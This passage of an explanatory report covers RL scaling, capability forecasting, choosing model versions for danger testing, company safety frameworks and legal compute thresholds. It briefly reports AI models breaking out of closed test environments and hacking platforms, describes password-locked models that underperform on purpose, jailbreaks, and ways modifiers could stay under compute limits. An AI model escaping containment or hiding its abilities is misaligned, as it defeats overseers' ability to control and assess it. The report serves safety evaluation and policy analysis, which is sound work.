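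To test the formula, the researchers left out one run at a time and predicted it from the others. The typical error was 1.0 percentage point when they knew the network's loss, and 1.9 points when they also had to predict the loss.

They then used the formula to compare hundreds of ways to divide each computing budget. The best share for RL was about 20 percent at the budget where a network with 50 million weights became the best choice, and about 28 percent where a network with 680 million weights did. Nearby divisions scored almost the same, so the exact percentages mean little, but the upward trend held. When the networks had 16 attempts at each puzzle, the larger ones gained little from RL, and extra pretraining was often a better use of compute. On hard puzzles, RL brought out some correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

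The same pattern appeared in a one-billion-parameter language model, which the team pretrained mostly on mathematical text and then trained with RL on mathematics problems. Versions with lower pretraining loss again scored higher after RL, and versions with more pretraining improved faster. The team tested only one model size, so this experiment could not show whether the best division of compute also carries over.

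Applying the formula to the largest models would be unsafe. The chess training budgets stop at about 10²¹ operations, and a training run of 10²⁶ is 100,000 times larger. When the researchers predicted all the runs of one model size from the other sizes, the typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes but 4.8 points for the largest, which is only about three times the size of the next one down. The formula also predicts that the score rises without limit as RL increases, so it must fail at some point, and the researchers describe it as a local approximation. Chess puzzles have a single correct solution and require no knowledge of the world, so they are a poor model of most dangerous tasks.

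### How RL gains level off

Devvrit Khatri and colleagues proposed a more realistic shape in 2025, an S-shaped curve with a ceiling:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^γ)

R₀ is the score before RL, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of RL that produces half the total gain, and γ sets how steep the curve is. Suppose the score starts at 20 percent, the ceiling is 80 percent and γ is 1. The model scores 25 percent with a tenth of C_mid, 50 percent with C_mid, and 75 percent with ten times C_mid. Another tenfold increase would raise the score only to 79 percent, though someone extrapolating from the earlier gains would expect nearly 100 percent.

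Early scores in an RL run are therefore weak evidence of the scores it will eventually reach. The chess study estimated ceilings only for its networks with 20 million weights, because finding them for larger networks would have required about ten times more RL in each run. Those ceilings ranged from 12 to 47 percent of puzzles solved, and networks with a lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings. Olmo 3.1's scores were still rising when its RL run ended, but it is unclear whether they were about to level off or would have risen much further with more RL.

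### Which early measurements predict the result

In the chess experiments, a curve based on pretraining loss explained 98 percent of the variation in scores between runs after 10²⁰ operations of RL, but only 70 percent straight after SFT. Some of the differences between networks after SFT seem to disappear during RL, so a developer who used scores after SFT to choose a model before paying for a long RL run might choose the wrong one.

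Two models with the same one-attempt score may also differ greatly in how many problems they can solve when given many attempts. The model that solves more gives RL more successes to reinforce, a difference the one-attempt score doesn't measure.

In 2025 Fan Chen and colleagues gave a theoretical account of this based on coverage, the probability that a model gives to high-quality answers. They argue that coverage determines whether post-training and repeated sampling can succeed, and they prove that next-token prediction implicitly improves it. The chess results are consistent with their account. After SFT, pretraining loss explained 77 percent of the variation in scores with one attempt and 89 percent with 16 attempts.

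Because these experiments hold the training data fixed, as Du and colleagues' did, they don't help an outsider compare two companies.

### How much comes from longer reasoning

RL can improve a model's reasoning, and it also teaches the model to use more run-time compute. Toby Ord has tried to separate these two effects by comparing an early reasoning model with its base model. The reasoning model still did better when both wrote answers of the same length, and Ord credits that part of the improvement to better reasoning learned in RL. But RL had also enabled the model to benefit from reasoning that was about 30 times as long, and the extra length contributed more to the improvement than the better reasoning did.

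Run-time compute shifts some of the cost of an ability from training the model to running it. Ord estimates that RL added only about 1 percent to the training cost of the first reasoning models, but that using them at full strength cost about 30 times as much per task. An increase from $1 to $30 per task would matter to a company serving millions of users, but probably not to an attacker with one valuable target. Forecasts of what the public will routinely use should therefore assume a different amount of run-time compute than forecasts of what one determined person could do.

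Ord also compared how much each kind of compute improves performance. In a chart that OpenAI published with o1, 100 times more run-time compute raised the score on AIME from about 20 to 80 percent. The same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. RL therefore needs roughly twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so ten times more RL compute helps about as much as three times more run-time compute. Later models fitted this ratio. OpenAI's o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to match its performance.

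Scaling up RL was cheap while RL was a small part of the total training cost. If RL costs 1 percent as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the same increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining, a factor of 5.5. In October 2025 Ord concluded that the leading companies could afford perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase, and that progress from scaling compute would then slow.

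Overall progress had not slowed by the middle of 2026. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score rose from 150.3 in October 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, or about 18 points a year. Ord's arithmetic could still be right, because pretraining began to improve again in early 2026 and companies may have found more efficient ways to do RL. But Ord's estimates come from charts for a few tests, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the main chart.

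### Converting gains into training compute

Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit for such improvements in 2023, when most of them were cheap additions to a finished model. The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply training compute to get the same rise in score without it. If each tenfold increase in pretraining adds s points, an improvement worth d points has a compute-equivalent gain of

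G = 10^(d/s)

On Anthropic's version of the capability index, GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4o, then s, the number of points gained per tenfold increase in pretraining compute, is 10. The improvement from GPT-4o to o1 was then equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 10^1.55, or about 35.

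The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If a tenfold increase were worth 12 points instead of 10, the gain would be about 20. On a task that more pretraining hardly improves, the gain becomes enormous because s is close to zero. The unit also leaves out the difference in cost that Ord describes. A developer pays for a larger pretraining run once, but somebody pays for o1's longer reasoning every time the model is used. The unit is useful for comparing past improvements on one test, but adding the gain to a trend in training compute won't reliably predict performance on other tasks.

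### Reasoning for longer than in training

Ord's comparison doesn't settle how far a model can keep improving as its run-time compute grows. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes gains from compute up to the amount per task used in training from any gains beyond that amount. Suppose a model never wrote more than 100,000 tokens per problem during RL. If it does better with a million tokens than with 100,000, it shows what Tillman calls "compute extrapolation". Otherwise, more compute improves its performance only within its training range.

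A few unusually long training tasks should not affect the classification, so Tillman sets the limit N at the 99th percentile. At most 1 percent of training compute went to tasks that used more than N. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which more compute stops helping. The slope p compares progress beyond N with the earlier trend f:

performance at C = f(N) + p × (f(C) − f(N))

Suppose a model scores 60 percent at N, and its score had been rising by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute. With a slope of 0.5 and no ceiling, it would score 70 percent at 100 times N. A ceiling of 10 times N would limit it to 65 percent, and with a slope of zero it would stay at 60 percent however long it reasoned.

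Tillman thinks o1 and DeepSeek's R1 stopped gaining from more run-time compute at about their training limits, and that companies began to get past those limits only in the year before November 2026, perhaps only in some fields. More compute is likely to keep helping for longer in mathematics or cyberattack, where a model can recognise partial progress, than in fields where it can't easily tell whether it is getting closer. If so, a cyberattack forecast should allow for someone who uses far more compute on one task than the developer ever did in training. An outsider can't calculate how much more, because companies don't publish how much compute their training tasks use.

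### Forecasts across a break

Epoch AI fits separate lines to the record-setting ECI scores of non-reasoning and reasoning models. Non-reasoning models improved by about 6 points a year, while reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, improved by 14 points a year.

The scores also allow a test of what earlier trends would have predicted. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026. Straight lines through earlier record-setting models give these forecasts for that date:

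| Models on the line | Points per year | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The five released before o1-mini | 2.3 | 133 |
| All ten non-reasoning models, up to February 2025 | 6.4 | 144 |
| The first six reasoning models, up to August 2025 | 14.0 | 162 |

The two lines without reasoning models are 29 and 19 points too low. The 6.4-point trend would have reached the June 2026 record in spring 2029. The line through the early reasoning models is within half a point when extended ten months ahead. These are Epoch's scores as of September 2026, so a forecaster at the time would have had slightly different ones. Extending a trend worked well while companies kept improving the same mixture of stages, but failed badly when they added a large new stage.

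Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran a more systematic test, fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and scoring their predictions of later data. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best across three metrics: the ECI, a mathematics index, and METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task that a model can complete half the time. The lines showed a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast. But forecasters couldn't have fitted the line for reasoning models before any existed. Heavier RL, more run-time compute and written-out reasoning also arrived within the same few months, so the break can't show how much each contributed.

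A fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 test, showed no acceleration. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and doesn't allow outside tools, and recent RL has not focused on this setting. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers and supply rewards for RL. Forecasters should therefore hesitate to apply the faster trend to persuasion or laboratory biology.

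Knowing that a new training stage is coming does not guarantee a good forecast either, because forecasters can still overestimate how much progress it will produce. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) describes having seen fairly good arguments that a large increase in RL would produce very fast progress in 2025, such as a time horizon of eight hours by August. Progress was only about 50% faster than before, with the time horizon doubling roughly every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 210 days historically.

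### When large-scale RL reached each company

If a new training stage causes a break, companies that adopt it at different times should speed up at different times. nostalgebraist made this argument in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (LessWrong, begun in 2024) after METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had accelerated. In nostalgebraist's reading of the ECI, the 2024 break was a break in OpenAI's models, which then led the field. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Two separate speed-ups would have made the field's progress four times as fast, but each company seems to have doubled its pace only once. Anthropic's break could therefore reflect the same move to large-scale RL, about a year later.

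Epoch's scores partly support this. Anthropic's models improved by about 11 points a year from Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 13 a year from there to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and 22 a year from there to Fable 5. But the last figure depends heavily on Fable 5 itself, since the rate is only 16 points a year if measured to Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days earlier. Kaplan also credits large-scale RL with gains that Anthropic's models had made by February 2025, which makes it less plausible that large-scale RL first arrived late that year. Anthropic might still have increased RL greatly in late 2025.

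METR favours a different explanation. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. They thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025, so nostalgebraist's account of how the break began could still be right. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models.

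Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's published graph and finds that it also fits a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. If that reading is right, a bigger pretrained model accounts for part of the apparent acceleration.

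The explanations lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic was catching up on RL, its pace need not increase further, and other companies that are late to large-scale RL may still speed up in a similar way. If the cause was a jump in model size, progress may slow again until the next jump. If the cause was AI assistance, better models should speed up the work on their successors, and a straight-line forecast will predict that dangerous abilities arrive later than they actually will.

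Forecasters can still use a trend fitted before a new stage to predict what happens if no such stage arrives. If a dangerous ability lies 20 ECI points above today's best model, models improving at 14 points a year would reach it in about 17 months. If a new stage doubled the rate after six months, they would reach it in just under a year. A forecaster who gives such a stage a one-in-four chance of arriving within six months should therefore give the ability at least about a one-in-four chance of arriving within the year. The developer may know much sooner whether a new stage will speed up progress, because it can try the stage on small models first, as the chess researchers did with RL.

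## Which version of a model to test for danger

Forecasts of dangerous abilities rely on test scores, and each score applies to one version of a model. A company may use a single pretraining run to make a base model, a version trained to help with any request, a version for release and perhaps another tuned for a specialist field. These versions can get very different scores on the same virology or hacking test. A low score is reassuring only if the version tested is at least as capable as the one a dangerous person could use.

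### Four versions and who could use them

The released version of a chatbot usually refuses dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers often block harmful questions and answers. To see what the model could do if these protections failed, developers make a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions without refusing. They can also give a version extra training in one field, such as biology, to see how much it improves.

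A single pretraining run can lead to very different test scores. Suppose the helpful-only version of a model answers 40 of 100 virology questions correctly. The released version refuses 90 of them and answers the other ten with the same accuracy, so it scores 4. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets past refusals, would raise the released version's score to 22 if it worked on half of the refused questions. Further training on biology might raise the helpful-only score from 40 to 50.

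| Source of the threat | What they can use | Closest version to test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | The product, with its refusals and monitoring | Released |
| User with a reliable jailbreak | The product, without its refusals | Helpful-only |
| Thief of the weights | The stolen model, unmonitored, plus any training they can afford | Helpful-only, or tuned for a domain |
| User of open weights | The same, legally and for years | Tuned for a domain |
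| The developer or its staff | Unreleased models and a very large computing budget | The newest internal version |

The table leaves out the base model because few attackers would choose to use one, although a thief might steal it to train it further.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers most of these threats. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends protection against malicious employees, including the chief executive. Such employees may have internal tools with fewer restrictions than the product. In May 2025 Anthropic had excluded insiders from the security standard it then used for biological misuse. It reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to allow this than theft. The helpful-only version is a reasonable stand-in for both a jailbroken model and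 a stolen one, so an evaluator doesn't need to settle which is more likely.

The released version still needs testing, since only that test shows whether the safeguards work. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such a company needs one test to measure the dangerous ability its safeguards must contain and another to measure how well they contain it.

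### The case for testing base models

RLHF might hide some abilities even after an evaluator has removed the refusals. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, reportedly tried using the GPT-4 base model as a writing assistant, and it identified him from the text. A programmer reportedly gave the base model two draft paragraphs of a blog post and, after about two rounds, got back a link to the draft's online folder with the programmer's name in it.

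People who experiment with base models call this ability "truesight". A chat model is less likely to show it, because its training discourages bold guesses and it replies as an assistant instead of continuing the user's text. A scammer could use the ability to find someone's private account from their public writing, then exploit what the account reveals. An evaluator who tested for phishing by asking a chat model to build fake websites would not discover the ability.

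The argument for open-ended exploration is mainly about forecasting. A fixed list of tasks can only reveal abilities someone thought to test for, and future models may be dangerous in ways nobody has thought of. Supporters compare open-ended exploration to Jane Goodall's years of watching chimpanzees in the wild, an approach more likely than a controlled experiment to turn up something unexpected.

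The evidence is anecdotal, though. The stories don't include a count of how often the base model named the wrong person, and Drexler has published a lot of distinctive writing that was probably in the training data. A fairer test would use a thousand anonymous texts written after pretraining ended and compare how many authors each version could name. The evaluator could also check the probability the base model gave each name. RLHF may distort these probabilities, as it did for GPT-4's exam answers. If a helpful-only chat model did as well when told to guess freely, evaluators would have little reason to use the base model for this purpose.

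Base models are also hard to test on the tasks that cause the most concern. They often continue a request instead of answering it, and as GPT-3 showed, a good prompt only partly fixes this. The problem is worse on long tasks. Suppose a task takes 200 commands, and the base model writes each one in the required format 98 percent of the time. If one malformed command ends the attempt, the model will finish fewer than 2 percent of its attempts, even if it makes every decision correctly. The evaluator would record failures that a small amount of SFT could fix.

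A little fine-tuning is usually a better test of what a model can do than a clever prompt. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues found support for this in 2024, using models they had trained to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored full performance without the password. But the researchers had hidden these abilities on purpose, and abilities that go unnoticed after ordinary training may be harder to bring out.

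In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to test base models with tailored prompts, as well as versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. Under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, evaluators instead test a version that almost never refuses, with the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds (programs that give a model tools and organise its work). This is a sensible way to judge a model that is about to go on sale.

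The base model remains useful for predicting what the next round of post-training will do. In Qu's experiments, a few successes in thousands of attempts were the only sign of what RL would later make common. RL can also reduce the number of problems a model can solve at all, so a test of the finished assistant might miss an ability that different training would bring out. Most leading companies don't release their base models, so outside evaluators can look for such signs only if the company lets them.

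### Fine-tuning for the worst case

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to estimate how dangerous other people could make them. Eric Wallace and colleagues describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared the fine-tuned models with o3, which was available only through OpenAI, and with other developers' open-weight models.

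The fine-tuned models did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged below its "High" threshold in both fields. In biology, High means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. gpt-oss might have increased biological capabilities slightly compared with the other open models, but it was not a substantial advance over what people could already download. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

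This was a demanding test, because OpenAI knew more about RL and had far more computing power than almost any attacker in August 2025. But the weights remain available while training methods improve. Systems such as *ImproveAnyTask* already automate much of the work of retraining a model. Someone could also fine-tune gpt-oss on solutions from a stronger open model released later, much as DeepSeek used R1 to teach a small Qwen model. OpenAI's result is therefore a good estimate of the risk at release but only a lower bound on the risk in later years.

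Comparing a new model with those already available can also miss a large gain that builds up over many releases. If each new open model scores three points higher in biology than the best one before it, no single release adds much, but ten releases add 30 points. The comparison with o3 avoids this problem, as long as OpenAI keeps o3 as the reference point for later releases.

How much fine-tuning adds also depends on pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, published the same month, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion weights, then measured how well the models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added in post-training could withstand. However,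 they could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt.

An evaluator therefore can't measure the gain from fine-tuning once and add it to every base model's score. A model pretrained on the relevant papers may need only a little fine-tuning to use them well, while a model whose pretraining data was filtered to remove those papers has to learn the material first. The filtered model may also look safer than it is if the evaluator doesn't let it search for documents.

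### What triggers a new test

A test result goes out of date as the company continues training the model. Early frameworks set numerical limits on how much could change before the next test, often measured in effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra computing power. Anthropic's first policy required comprehensive tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or three months of post-training improvements. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after a sixfold increase or three months of progress in fine-tuning. OpenAI's first framework called for tests after a doubling or a major algorithmic breakthrough.

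All three companies have since dropped the compute figures. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April 2026 and Anthropic's current policy from July. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August 2026. OpenAI was still applying its existing thresholds in September.

| Company | What triggers a new assessment | Version tested | Margin for later improvement |
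|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three to six months since the last report, or a model with significantly greater capability or risk | Not fixed | No set size |
| OpenAI | A deployment that might reach a threshold its existing safeguards don't cover | Almost never refuses; fine-tuned if the weights will be released | Results count as a lower bound |
| Google DeepMind | First external release, or a later version with important new capabilities | Given suitable tools and run-time compute | Alert thresholds that give early warning |

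Anthropic first relaxed its schedule in October 2024, when it extended the limit on post-training from three months to six. Under the three-month limit, its teams had run tests often instead of improving them. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late. More seriously, some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models. But these techniques can change a score a great deal, so a thorough test run late is probably more useful than one run on time without them.

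The 2024 policy also called for tests on models without the safety training that might hide their abilities. The current policy calls for evidence and arguments about each threat, but doesn't specify which version to test. The consequences of a bad result have changed too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has presented the most demanding protections as recommendations for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow them alone.

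A trigger based on capability has a clear advantage over one based on compute, because it applies whether the improvement came from RL, distillation, better mid-training or any other training stage. It can also catch a series of small updates if the company compares each new version with the last one it fully assessed, as Google DeepMind does. For example, if a gain of six points requires a new assessment and each update adds two, the third update would trigger an assessment, even though it is only two points better than the version before it.

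A company has to measure a model's capability in some way before it can decide whether the model needs full testing. After a post-training run, Google DeepMind checks for a material change in capability using information such as the model's size, its origin and its scores on general benchmarks. This check takes little enough effort to do often, but a round of RL aimed at one field, such as finding software flaws, could produce a large gain there and hardly affect a general score. Google DeepMind may also run a lighter version of its danger tests, which would help if it did this whenever training had targeted a relevant field.

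OpenAI runs automated tests before each covered deployment, and adds slower studies such as laboratory trials when it wants more evidence. It said in 2025 that reasoning methods could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, so it was releasing models more often and needed tests fast enough to keep up. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for models it distils or fine-tunes from one below the High threshold, unless it has reason to expect a significant increase in capability. That seems reasonable for a small copy of a larger model, but it would be a poor assumption for a model that had just been through a long new RL run.

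### Danger before release

A model can cause harm before any customer has access to it. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, recalls that AI models broke out of companies' closed test environments and hacked platforms such as Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. A rule that requires testing only before public release would not protect against this.

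An OpenAI model called Astra reached the company's highest danger level while still unreleased. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after recent tests, it could not rule out that Astra had a "Critical" ability in cybersecurity. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra had this ability, according to *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

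OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for Critical models during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them, and calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified those safeguards. Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds about 20 percent to computing costs. In November OpenAI published separate safeguards for research, internal use and external use. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

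Anthropic has to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed. Gangwar reports that the company has introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. If both periods began on the same day, the company could use the model for 16 days to improve later ones before outsiders saw the analysis.

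Google DeepMind does its full assessment for a model's first external release, although it also examines models at other points in development. For automated AI research, it argues that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into using its models than it does itself, so it looks at test scores and at how much its models are speeding up its own research. This avoids having to guess what an outsider could get out of the model, but it is hard to tell how much of a speed-up inside a company is due to the model, as METR found at Anthropic.

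Anthropic now works with embedded outside evaluators who have employee-like access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes making such evaluators part of future AI legislation. Evaluators with this access could compare an unreleased internal model with the released one to measure what tests of the public product miss.

### How much room to leave

A company that acts only when a model reaches a dangerous level may act too late, because the model could pass that level between tests. Anthropic's first policy therefore included a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the warning level and the dangerous level. With a test after every fourfold increase, a model that fell just short of the warning level at one test would still need 1.5 times its effective compute at the next test to reach the dangerous level.

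Anthropic admitted in 2024 that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the buffer and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It replaced the numerical buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities could change suddenly with scale.

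Post-training makes a fixed buffer even harder to justify. On the assumptions used earlier to convert capability scores into compute, the step from GPT-4o to o1 was equivalent to about 35 times as much pretraining, which is nearly six times the whole buffer. Effective compute is supposed to include such gains, so the fourfold rule should have led to tests along the way. But the developer of the first reasoning model could not have known the conversion rate until it had seen how much the training improved the model's capabilities.

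Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment. The idea can be written as

A = D − v × t

where A is the alert threshold, D the dangerous score, v the expected rate of improvement and t the time until the next assessment. If the dangerous score is 80, models improve by 3 points a month and the next assessment is four months away, the alert belongs at 68. If a new kind of RL doubles the rate, it belongs at 56. A company that left it at 68 would raise no alarm over a model scoring 67, whose successor could score 91 by the next assessment.

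Google DeepMind allows for this by testing more often or moving the threshold when progress speeds up. It may also change an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant. This flexibility is useful when a test turns out too easy, but it depends on the company's own judgement. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, criticises the limited external accountability.

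OpenAI doesn't set a numerical margin. It treats the results of any single round of tests as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model. It begins work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before making a formal decision. This gives it time to prepare, but outsiders can't tell how far below the threshold that work begins.

The right margin also depends on who has the model. A company that serves a model from its own computers can test it again in a few months and tighten the safeguards, so the margin only has to cover that interval. If the weights are open or stolen, the margin has to cover all the improvements other people make for as long as the model is worth using. If better fine-tuning and tools added one point a month for three years, a model would have to score below 44 at release to stay below a dangerous score of 80.

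## How laws count training compute across stages

The leading AI companies have removed fixed compute figures from their testing schedules, but several laws still use them to define which models are regulated. Lawmakers who set such a figure also have to decide which operations count towards it, and their answers have differed since 2023.

### Why lawmakers count operations

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) traces legal thresholds for training compute to scaling laws, the observation that models trained with more compute tend to perform better. When a model crosses a threshold, its developer takes on further duties, such as testing the model, reporting the results and securing the weights. Crossing the threshold does not prove that the model is dangerous.

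A developer decides roughly how much compute to use before training starts, so it knows in advance whether a law with a compute threshold will apply. Test scores are available only after training, and a law that relied on them alone would have to require every developer to run the tests. A compute threshold exempts nearly all developers from that requirement. At the end of 2024, about 20 known models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and none was known to have been trained with more than 10²⁶.

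When a compute threshold serves as a first filter, missing a dangerous model is a much more serious error than catching a harmless one. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some tests and paperwork, but nobody is required to test a dangerous model below it.

### What the legal texts include

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until the Secretary of Commerce set other conditions. It did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

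The European Union's AI Act uses a lower figure and a broader count. Article 51(2) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if the "cumulative" compute used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ operations. Recital 111, which guides interpretation, includes all activities intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. RLVR clearly qualifies, but training a model to refuse dangerous requests arguably does not, since its purpose is to change what the model tends to do.

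California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, set a separate compute threshold for fine-tuning. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. As Pistillo and Villalobos read it, fine-tuning a model that wasn't already covered would not have counted, so a developer could have pretrained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, fine-tuned with 3 × 10²⁵ more and stayed outside the bill's scope. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, questioning whether a threshold should depend on cost and compute or on a system's risks.

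SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but also counts compute from any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A separate clause in the version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois has since become the third state with a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

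| Text | Line (operations) | Later training | Model-written data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Counts if meant to enhance capabilities | Generating it counts |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ | Counts only on a model already above the line | Not mentioned |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Fine-tuning, RL and other material changes count | Not mentioned |
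| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10²⁶ | Not spelled out | Separate clause for distilled models |

### Adding up a model under the EU guidelines

The AI Act doesn't specify when a modified model becomes a new one. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pretraining run, and everything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. A company therefore can't reset the compute count by renaming a version that has had another round of RL.

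The compute used to generate synthetic training data counts too, even if the provider generated the data before pretraining began. The Commission made an exception for publicly accessible synthetic data. This is practical, because a developer who downloads a public data set may not know how much compute was used to produce it. The exception also means that a model can learn from published solutions without the compute used to generate them counting toward its total.

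Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations for pretraining, 10²⁴ to generate synthetic data and 3 × 10²⁴ for RL. No single stage reaches the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, so the model is presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

The result can depend on how the developer counts operations within a stage. In the GRPO recipe described earlier, training on a token takes six operations per weight, while generating the token and running it through a reference copy take another four. Counting only the training operations would put RL at 1.8 × 10²⁴. If the developer also left out the synthetic data, the total would be 9.8 × 10²⁴, just under the 10²⁵ threshold. Recital 111 rules out this count because generating the answers is as much a part of enhancing the model as updating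 its weights. SB 53 names reinforcement learning but settles the question less clearly.

### When someone else modifies the model

Many companies adapt models they did not train. Making each of them responsible for the whole model would discourage even trivial fine-tuning, so the Commission's guidelines set an indicative limit. A company that modifies another's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute.

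If the original model was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the limit is 10²⁵. A company that adds 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations of RL therefore becomes a provider, while one that adds 9 × 10²⁴ does not. Because the original model was already above the systemic-risk line, the new provider also takes on the duties for systemic-risk models.

If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations. A company that modified the same model without knowing its training compute would become a provider at a third of the amount that applies to a company that knew it. The original developer's customers therefore have a reason to ask for the figure.

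The rule is easy to apply, but it allows the most additional training on the models that are already the most capable. A company can add 9 × 10²⁴ operations to the large model in the example without becoming a provider, but adding 1.1 × 10²⁴ would make it one if the original model used only 3 × 10²⁴. Two companies could also modify the large model one after the other, each adding 9 × 10²⁴, and increase its total training by 60 percent without either crossing the limit, on a plain reading.

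SB 53 is more lenient towards developers who modify existing models. It defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, enough training compute to meet the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Someone who downloads a model above that threshold and gives it a short but dangerous round of training does not become a frontier developer by doing so.

### Loopholes and proposed repairs

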